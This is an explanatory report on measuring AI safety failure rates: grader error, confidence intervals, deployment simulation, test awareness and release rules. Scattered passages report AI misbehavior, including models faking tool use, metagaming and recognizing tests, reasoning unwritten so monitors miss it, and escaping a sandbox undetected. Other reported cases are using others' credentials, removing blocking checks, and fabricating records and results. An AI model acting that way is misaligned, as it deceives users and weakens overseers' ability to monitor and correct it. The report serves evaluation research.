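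When violations are rare, checking a sample of the flagged responses is more efficient than measuring the grader's specificity. If people in the first example read 200 of the 1,089 flagged responses, chosen at random, they would find about 17 real violations. From that, they could estimate that the grader caught violations in roughly 0.05% to 0.13% of all responses. This takes 200 human judgments, compared with the 38,000 needed to measure specificity precisely enough.

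Reviewing flagged outputs cannot reveal violations the grader missed, so the developer also needs a set of known violations to measure what share the grader catches. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing up the human-labeled cases in a way that narrows the confidence interval.

A monitor's miss rate may have to be estimated from only a few known violations. OpenAI tested its monitor for coding-agent misbehavior on 21 real transcripts that it had labeled as severe. It ran the monitor ten times on each transcript, and the monitor gave the severe label in 97.6% of the 210 runs. Repeated runs do not add independent cases, and even a perfect result on 21 independent cases would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 13%. On 63 borderline cases, the monitor gave the severe label only 69% of the time.

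A monitor may also be worse at catching failures that its instructions don't describe. OpenAI tested this by removing the description of each type of misbehavior from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or above on OpenAI's severity scale from 0 to 4, but it rated fewer than half of them at level 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4, so they could miss many new kinds of severe misbehavior.

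### Standard errors and related prompts

Even with a perfect grader, the measured rate depends on which prompts happen to be in the test. The standard error describes how much the rate would typically vary between random samples of the same size. For a rate p measured on n independent prompts, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. If a model fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts, its failure rate is 5% ± 1.4 points. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many prompts.

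The formula makes the interval too narrow if the prompts are related. Anthropic's influence-operations test has 160 conversations, but they come from only 16 scenarios. A model that helps invent fictitious citizens in one conversation will probably do so in others from the same scenario. To allow for this, a developer can multiply the standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of conversations per scenario and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario. If a model passed 80% of the 160 conversations, the interval would be ± 6 points with no correlation and ± 15 points with a correlation of 0.5. In the second case, the 160 conversations would give no more information than about 29 independent ones. A developer can also calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole scenarios, just as the study of AI reviewers resampled whole papers.

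Running the same prompts several times can also make a sample look larger than it is. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test and its accuracy on all similar questions. Suppose a model always fails on 10 of 100 prompts and never on the rest. Running each prompt ten times gives 1,000 results and an exact failure rate of 10% for those 100 prompts. For similar prompts in general, the interval around that rate is still about ±6 percentage points, because the developer has sampled only 100 of them.

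Repeating a question helps when a model's answers to it vary. NIST compares two groups of questions, one about simple tables and the other about formal logic, on which the models it tested averaged about 83%. Results on the table questions varied more from question to question, while results on the logic questions varied more between runs of the same question. A tester with a fixed budget would therefore gain more from adding new questions in the first group, and could gain more from repeating questions in the second.

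### What a small test cannot settle

Anthropic's test conversations about suicide and self-harm show how uncertain the results of a small test can be. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout.

| Claude model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
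| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14) | not available |

About 47 independent conversations would give an interval of ± 14 points around 60%. Fable 5.1 scored six points higher than Mythos 5, but the interval for the difference is about ± 20 points, so it could be anywhere from 14 points worse to 26 points better. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, yet their scores differ by four points.

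Fable 5.1 scored nine points below Opus 5, with an interval of about ± 17 points, so the test is inconclusive for that comparison too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 54% and 60%, Anthropic would need about 1,060 independent conversations for each model. This calculation, called a power analysis, is most useful before a test, when the developer can still change the number of prompts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends it where possible.

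The small test is still large enough to answer some questions. The claude.ai system prompt raised Fable 5.1's score by 34 points, with an interval of about ± 16, so chance cannot plausibly explain the improvement. The top of the interval for the API without a system prompt is 74%, so the model probably mishandles at least a quarter of such conversations there, and a developer can tell that this needs fixing without running a larger test.

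### When a test finds no failures

Fable 5's 100% on claude.ai has no interval beside it. When a model never fails, the standard formula gives an interval of zero width, which would imply that the rate has no uncertainty. The formula is also unreliable close to 100%. For example, Fable 5.1's 94% ± 7 extends to 101%, which is impossible.

For a test without failures, the developer can instead ask how high the true failure rate could be without making a clean result very unlikely. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

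(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If Fable 5's 100% score came from about 50 independent conversations, its true failure rate could be as high as about 6%, so the score does not show that Fable 5 is better than Fable 5.1 on that measure.

To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 tests with no failures. If one test fails, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, so the developer would need around 470,000 tests in total with no other failures. The test prompts must also resemble the use the claim covers.

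A single failure can make one model look worse than another. On Anthropic's test of 300 harmful requests about elections, Mythos 5.1 scored 99.67% without a system prompt and Opus 5 scored 100%, a difference of one request. With a sample of this size, even Opus 5's perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence.

The bound also holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches only a fraction s of them, the limit becomes about 3/(s × n). For example, if human checks showed that a grader caught 20% of individual failures, 1,000 tests without a flag would still allow a failure rate of up to about 1.5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic judge of transaction agents in live use that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns and reported a failure rate of 0% for one batch. The paper argues that such a result puts no limit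 on the true rate without independent human data. Its one-fifth figure can't be used directly as s, because it counts patterns of failure rather than individual messages.

When a test set is very large, poor specificity produces many false alarms. A grader with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 3,000 of 300,000 clean tests, and people would have to read all of those before the developer could say there had been no failures.

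### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Some prompts are harder than others, so if a developer tests two models on different prompts, one model may get an easier set. Testing both on the same prompts removes this source of chance. The developer should then compare the results prompt by prompt.

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 1,000 prompts. Both fail on 70 of them, A alone fails on 30, and B alone fails on 10. The failure rates are 10% for A and 8% for B. If the developer treats the results as two separate samples, the difference is 2 points ± 2.5, so it could be due to chance. A paired comparison uses only the 40 prompts on which the models differ and gives 2 points ± 1.2, which is good evidence that B is better.

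Liu and colleagues compared graders by repeatedly resampling the test items and recalculating the difference between two graders on the same sample. They found that pplx was 9.3 points better than jev at detecting broken instructions, with an interval from 7.2 to 11.5. At detecting statements that a source did not support, pplx was only 0.1 points better, with an interval from −1.4 to 1.6.

Outsiders usually can't make paired comparisons, because system cards give only one average for each model. They can only combine the two models' intervals, which tends to overstate the uncertainty in the difference when the models tend to fail on the same prompts. Even developers find it harder to pair conversations with a simulated user, because the user's messages depend on the model's replies, but they can still pair the results by scenario.

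### Checking dozens of categories at once

If nothing has changed between two models, a test at the usual 5% significance level will still show a change one time in 20. OpenAI's table of hard prompts for GPT-5.5 has nine categories, so testing them all would carry a 37% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁹) if the tests were independent. Anthropic's harmful-request test has 112 combinations of policy area and language. Testing them all would produce five or six false alarms on average, and about half would look like regressions.

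One remedy is to demand stronger evidence when making more comparisons. Liu and colleagues made 25 comparisons with jev and used Holm's method, which sorts the results by p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the two graders were equally good. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/25, or 0.002, the next below 0.05/24, and so on until one fails. The advantage of pplx over jev passed this test for three of the five types of error.

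Stricter tests also miss more real regressions, and missing one may be the worse mistake before a release. A developer can instead use the 5% level to pick out suspicious categories, then test those again on new prompts and read the failures. The GPT-5 card gives an example of reading the failures. The fast model, gpt-5-main, did worse than GPT-4o in several categories, and OpenAI attributed three of the drops to noise. Two others, in threatening hate and sexual exploitation, were statistically significant. Researchers read the sexual-exploitation responses and found policy violations of low severity. OpenAI said it would work on both categories.

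A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real. GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 in six of the nine categories, and OpenAI says that most of the drops were not significant. If each category's score were equally likely to rise or fall, six or more of the nine would drop about a quarter of the time, so this pattern is weak evidence of an overall decline. Testing all the categories together could detect a small decline that separate tests would miss.

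Reporting the largest drop that the data cannot rule out would be more useful to whoever approves the release. Fable 5.1 was not significantly worse than Mythos 5 in conversations about self-harm, but the data cannot rule out a drop as large as 14 points.

### Guidance on reporting uncertainty

NIST released the first public draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark tests, on January 30, 2026. NIST accepted comments until March 31, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network's guidance, published in July, still links to that draft. Neither document is binding on developers.

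The draft covers statistical analysis, the sharing of test data and the need to qualify claims. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft identifies two sources of chance variation, the model's answers and the choice of test items, and warns that the analysis may not account for prompt format or the test environment. The Princeton researchers want the draft to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They also ask for worst-case results and the severity of failures, which an average can hide.

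The International Network recommends reporting every result with a standard error or an interval. However, its guidance mainly covers what models can do, and it explicitly excludes tests of refusals and of how models tend to behave. The same statistics apply to those tests, but a developer looking for official advice on measuring policy violations will find little there about rare events.

Anthropic prints an interval beside most of the safety rates in the Fable 5.1 card, but OpenAI's table of hard prompts for GPT-5.5 lists scores to three decimal places without intervals or the number of prompts. The score for extremism fell from 1.000 to 0.925, and a reader cannot tell whether the new model failed 3 times in 40 or 75 times in 1,000.

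## How well tests predict failure rates after release

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both had perfect scores on OpenAI's hard prompts about extremism, but the rate of extremist replies in real ChatGPT conversations rose from 0.8 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. These rates appear in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study of how well tests predict how a model will behave after release.

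Even with an accurate grader and plenty of prompts, a test can mispredict failure rates in real use if its prompts differ from what users write. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the hard prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. But in ChatGPT, violations involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving violence.

The way people use a model also changes after release. People bring new kinds of work to a more capable model, developers connect it to new tools, and news events and school terms change what people ask about. A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested.

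### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation is meant to avoid these problems by using the openings of real conversations as test prompts. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with its current model and keeps each conversation only up to that message. OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details first. It left out temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and traffic from Enterprise customers, its own employees, the API and its coding agent Codex. The forecasts therefore apply best to the kinds of ChatGPT conversations it kept.

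The new model then writes only the next reply. The earlier turns still come from a conversation with the old model, so the simulation cannot show how the conversation would have gone with the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments but found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed. The developer adds any important ones to its list and freezes the grader's instructions for each kind. The forecast is the share of simulated replies that the grader flags under those instructions. If the instructions weren't frozen, a developer could adjust them after seeing the real outcomes and make a poor forecast look good.

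After the release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations. It can then check whether any kind of misbehavior was missing from the list, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were to the observed ones.

Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides their mistakes. The comparison shows whether the simulated conversations resemble real ones, but it doesn't test the graders' accuracy. If a grader misses half of all violations both times, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while both are half the true rate.

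### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Nine covered forbidden content, and the rest covered misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tool use.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest evidence, because the researchers registered them before seeing the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. The researchers registered the first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

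The table shows the nine categories that OpenAI's hard prompts also cover. The real and simulated rates are per 100,000 replies. Each cell gives the GPT-5.2 figure first, then the GPT-5.4 figure.

| Category | Real rate | Simulated rate | Failures on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Hate | 17.8 → 39.0 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 2.1% → 5.7% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 → 12.3 | 7.3 → 7.9 | 0.9% → 3.4% |
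| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% |
| Self-harm | 5.0 → 3.7 | 6.2 → 5.5 | 4.7% → 1.3% |
| Other sexual content | 88.7 → 110.2 | 100.3 → 92.1 | 3.9% → 6.7% |
| Violence | 11.4 → 13.7 | 9.5 → 11.5 | 9.1% → 16.9% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 → 11.4 | 19.7 → 12.0 | 7.7% → 0.0% |
| Harassment | 56.0 → 63.4 | 37.6 → 36.5 | 19.0% → 21.0% |

Simulation and the hard prompts each predicted the direction of change correctly in seven of the nine categories. Of the four rates that changed at least 1.5-fold, simulation got all four right and the hard prompts got two.

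Across three releases, 13 changes were at least that size. Simulation predicted the direction of 12 (92%) and the hard prompts predicted seven (54%). The two methods disagreed on five changes, and simulation was right on all five. Three of those five were in extremism, where the hard prompts produced no failures for any model and so could not predict a change. On the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times, little better than chance.

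In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast of how often a failure would occur after release was off by a factor of 1.5. For a failure that really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, that would mean predicting 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some failures are a hundred times as common as others. Any forecast that put harassment far above extremism would correlate well with the real rates, and reusing the previous model's rates would do that.

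Williams and colleagues therefore also compared simulation with a forecast of no change. For a predicted rate p and K violations in N real replies, they calculated a penalty:

penalty = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A forecast's penalty is lower when it gave the real count a higher probability. Simulation had a lower penalty than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66), so it was not better overall. Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which made the no-change forecast hard to beat. Simulation had the lower penalty in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer doesn't know before a release which rates will change that much, so it can't use simulation only for those categories.

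The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Simulation did worse on average, but by the penalty formula, the two methods would have been about level if this one forecast had been exact.

The evidence that simulation predicts rates better than hard prompts do is also modest. The researchers converted hard-prompt results into predicted rates by fitting a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. Simulation was closer in six of nine categories, and its advantage in average penalty had a p-value of 0.047. But that p-value includes corrections the researchers made after seeing the outcomes, and they say it should not count as confirmation. For the forecasts registered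 before release, the p-value was 0.13.

One of those corrections was to GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which the team had recorded as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This single error made the forecast of no change look worse than it was. With the error in place, the p-value for beating that forecast was 0.20.

The audit for unlisted failures has been tested less. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found in hindsight that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before that release. For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real replies and found no new kind of misbehavior. They conclude that any kind they missed occurred no more than about once in 35,000 replies. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 cases, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. The conclusion assumes that the audit detects any behavior that occurs at least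 ten times in the sample, and catching one fairly common behavior in hindsight is weak evidence for that.

### Why some forecasts missed

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, which Williams and colleagues call environment error, or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. To separate the two, they also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. The overall error is then the product of two ratios:

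forecast / real rate = (A / B) × (B / real rate)

Here A is the forecast, the rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, and B is the rate when GPT-5.4 continues its own. The first ratio measures the effect of the change in prompts. The second measures environment error, because the model and the conversations are the same as in real use. The two effects can cancel out, so the forecast can be right by luck, for example if the environment halves a rate and the older prompts double it.

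Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for at least an eightfold error in the forecast for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will do.

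The effect of changing prompts may have been small partly because the releases were similar, as successive versions of one product over less than a year. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do, such as access to a new kind of tool.

Failure rates also vary while the same model is in use. For the typical category, rates varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might give better forecasts. This variation also affects comparisons after release. The researchers measured GPT-5.4 in its second and third weeks, and those rates may not hold three months later.

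### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could make a test misleading even if its tasks were typical of real use. Models could already tell tests from real use in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study that asked models whether 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests or real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models also tended to mistake real use for a test.

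Williams and colleagues compared real ChatGPT conversations, simulated ones and traditional tests, all with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Other monitors searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for "metagaming" (reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work) and for statements that it was being tested for alignment.

The detector classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Signs of a test included exam-style questions and requests to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with homework.

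Unprompted thinking about being tested was rarer than recognizing a test when asked. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment-test transcripts and 0.018% of real conversations. Metagaming rates were 62% to 76% in alignment tests and 0.12% in real use. On all three measures, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

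This comparison favored simulation because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a forecast, the new model continues conversations that contain an older model's replies, and a capable model might detect the difference in style.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In an OpenAI study from November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of the usual fear, which is that models behave better when they know they are being watched, so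 tests understate the danger.

The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain this. When a model correctly guessed the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. The researchers caution that the test cases and real cases matched only roughly, and that six models is a small sample.

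OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the test still helped to compare models, because those that did better in it also tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore use such a test to choose between two models, but could still be badly wrong about how often either will fail.

Low failure rates are harder to interpret when a model often recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before release. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment because it recognized the tests so often. OpenAI reports even more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The blogger thezvi sees similar scores as a sign that developers are losing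 ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time.

Comparing two models' written signs of test awareness can also mislead, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

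Based on its tests, UK AISI reports in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than it expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives the figures. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the previous best model had managed problems of about six minutes.

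OpenAI's graders use the model's written reasoning to detect deception and other misaligned actions. If a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, the graders may miss the same kinds of failures before and after release, and the forecast failure rate would still seem accurate.

Monitors that see only a model's actions can miss failures. UK AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off the monitor, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The model was told to escape and its safeguards were off, so these results are weak evidence of how often it would try to escape on its own. They do suggest that a monitor's miss rate can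 rise from one model to the next, which would make failures seem rarer after release than they are.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent may run hundreds of commands that depend on files, websites and other systems. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses.

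They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. To make the simulator's responses realistic, they gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services. When the new model issued the same command as the old model, the simulator could return the recorded result. It could also run some commands on the copied code.

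To test the realism, the researchers showed another GPT-5.4 model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. The simulated version passed as real 11.6% of the time with no extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. GPT-5.4's simulated rates of misbehavior were also similar to its real ones. However, a stronger model might spot flaws that GPT-5.4 missed. In December 2026, OpenAI warned that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation, so evaluation awareness is also a problem for replayed tasks.

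OpenAI has since used the method on newer models. In its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.25% of employees' coding tasks involved an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. The rate was higher than with GPT-5.5. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, it found roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as with Sol.

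The halving is a much smaller improvement than some of OpenAI's stress tests showed. On the simulated message board, for instance, the rate of following improper instructions fell to zero. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests measure different behavior. The simulation that showed the halving is probably a better guide to how much safer Astra is in everyday coding, but employees' work may include few of the situations in which the models differ most.

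### Forecasts by outsiders and other companies

Outside researchers cannot replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether they could use a public collection instead. WildChat contains conversations from 2023 and 2024, when people got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

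The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. An outsider could use them to learn roughly how common a failure is, but would often pick the wrong model as the safer one.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error for misaligned actions from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. WildChat may work better for OpenAI's models than for others, because it consists of conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers ask other developers to test public data against their own traffic, which would also show whether the method works outside OpenAI.

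Business Standard reports that Anthropic builds some of its test scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. This should make the scenarios harder for the model to recognize as tests, but it doesn't by itself predict how often a failure will occur after release, because Anthropic may choose unusually risky transcripts.

Nubank, a digital bank, simulates conversations with its customer-service agents before customers use them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) says that a batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and that the simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Tools that would change a customer's records return made-up responses, so the simulation cannot reveal slow systems or unintended changes to an account. Nubank uses the simulation to reject bad versions and relies on live results to decide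 whether to deploy. A simulation can be much less realistic if it only has to reject bad versions than if it has to predict a failure rate.

Results on tests built from past failures can also hold in real use. OpenAI paused a long-running agent after it misbehaved inside the company, and turned the incidents into tests. Improving the model on those tests led to safer behavior when OpenAI deployed it again. This supports using such tests to check whether a fix worked, but not to estimate how many other failures remain.

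### Failures too rare to simulate

OpenAI says its simulations could not be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that sends 100 million messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 500 times a day. A simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million, and if it finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million.

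A developer can detect somewhat rarer failures by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then adjusting the measured rate to match, which Williams and colleagues suggest for future work. Suppose 1% of conversations are risky, the model fails in one in 1,000 of those, and it never fails elsewhere. The overall rate is one in 100,000, so a random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain one failure on average. A sample of 100,000 risky conversations would contain about 100 failures, and the developer could multiply the measured rate by 1% to get the overall rate. But this works only if the developer knows which conversations are risky. A sample of only risky conversations would also miss any failures in the other 99%, and any that arise only when users do something new.

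OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors to look for the rarest and most serious failures. They change a task or its environment and adapt their next attempt to the model's response. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Like other stress tests, these audits can show that a failure is possible, but not how often users will encounter it.

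## How measured rates enter a release decision

A developer that can forecast how often a model will fail still has to decide how much failure to accept. That depends on what the failures do to people and on how many people use the model.

Suppose a chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day and fails in one of every 100,000, or 1,000 times a day. If each failure is a wrong date that wastes five minutes of someone's time, users lose about 83 hours a day in total, which is trivial for a service of that size. If each failure is dangerous medical advice that seriously harms one in 100 recipients, the chatbot injures ten people a day, or about 3,650 a year.

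To reduce injuries to one a month, the developer would have to cut the failure rate to about one in 30 million. Showing this by testing alone would take about 90 million conversations without a failure. For severe harms, the decision therefore has to rest partly on something other than a measured rate, such as a safeguard that blocks the advice before anyone reads it.

The choice of denominator also matters. A chatbot might give dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 conversations. If all of that advice occurs in conversations about health, and one conversation in 100 is about health, the chatbot fails in one of every 1,000 health conversations. A limit on the rate across all conversations would not reveal the higher rate.

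### Four kinds of decision rule

| Rule | Release the model if | What the log has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Its failure rate is below a set number | The prompts, the grader's version and every run of the test, including failed ones |
| No significant worsening | It is not measurably worse than the current model | Both models' results on the same prompts, with the same grader and settings |
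| Severity-weighted limit | Its failures, weighted by harm, total less than a set number | A severity level for each failure |
| Written argument | Reviewers accept that the evidence supports a claim of safety | The records behind each claim, including unfavorable ones |

A fixed limit is easy to check, but it means little if the developer chooses it after seeing the result. A developer who has measured a 4.8% failure rate, for example, can set the limit at 5%. A developer can also keep testing until the model passes. A model with a true failure rate of 6% has about a one in five chance of scoring 5% or lower on a test of 500 prompts. Over five such tests with fresh prompts, its chance of passing at least once is about two in three.

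OpenAI sets score limits on tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Crossing a limit is a reason to require stronger safeguards but doesn't by itself block a release. For some newer tests, OpenAI based the limits on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to revise them. OpenAI doesn't say in the Astra card whether it chose these limits before seeing Astra's scores, but the timing probably made no difference because Astra scored well below them. For example, it scored 0.40 on a protein test with a limit of 0.60.

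A developer's scoring method can also determine whether a model exceeds a limit. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge with a limit of 80%, Astra scored 63% when refusals counted as wrong and 90% when they counted as correct. OpenAI relied on the higher figure, which is the cautious choice because a model may be able to answer a question it refuses.

Developers sometimes disregard a result after a model reaches a limit. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without trained refusals could run an influence campaign, and the score fell in the range associated with Anthropic's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Those objections are reasonable, but Anthropic presumably knew about the simulated targets before it ran the test. Such judgments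 would be easier to trust if developers wrote down in advance which results they would disregard.

If a rule blocks release only when the new model is significantly worse than the old one, a worse model is more likely to pass when the test is small. Suppose the old model fails on 10 of 200 prompts and the new one on 18 of another 200. The failure rate has risen by four points, from 5% to 9%, but the confidence interval is ± 5 points, which includes zero, so the new model passes. If the rates were the same with 2,000 prompts each, the interval would be ± 1.6 points and the model would fail. OpenAI describes a drop in Astra's score for hateful content in image tests as not statistically significant, which is reassuring only if the test was large enough to detect a drop that matters. A stricter rule would require the developer to show that the new model is at most, say, two points worse. The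 200-prompt test could not show that, because its results are compatible with a nine-point rise.

The rule can also block a good tradeoff if it is applied to every measure separately. Astra's rate of unsafe responses to the most dangerous biology requests was 0.2%, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, compared with 1.1% for Sol. Most people would accept that tradeoff, though a biologist might not, because more of their harmless requests would be refused.

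Weighting failures by severity makes such trades explicit, but the choice of weights can decide the outcome. Suppose that in 100,000 conversations each, model A makes 100 mild errors and one severe error, and model B makes 50 mild errors and three severe ones. If a severe error counts as ten mild ones, B is better, at 80 against 110. If it counts as 100, A is better, at 200 against 350. The models tie at a weight of 25, so a developer that picks the weight after the test can pick the winner. It could also do this by labeling severe failures as mild.

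Sometimes the choice of severity weights doesn't change which model does better. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's actions at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 of Sol's. Astra also had fewer mild flags, so any sensible weighting would favor it overall. But the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, so a separate limit on that behavior could favor Sol.

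A written argument, often called a safety case, can combine evidence that does not reduce to one number. The main claim of OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The argument considers whether Astra could cause serious harm through hacking, either because someone misuses it or because it takes unauthorized actions on its own. On misuse, OpenAI cites the model's refusals, classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, and later detection of abusive accounts. On unauthorized actions, it cites a monitor that can stop the model while it works, and tests in which Astra never attacked planted targets.

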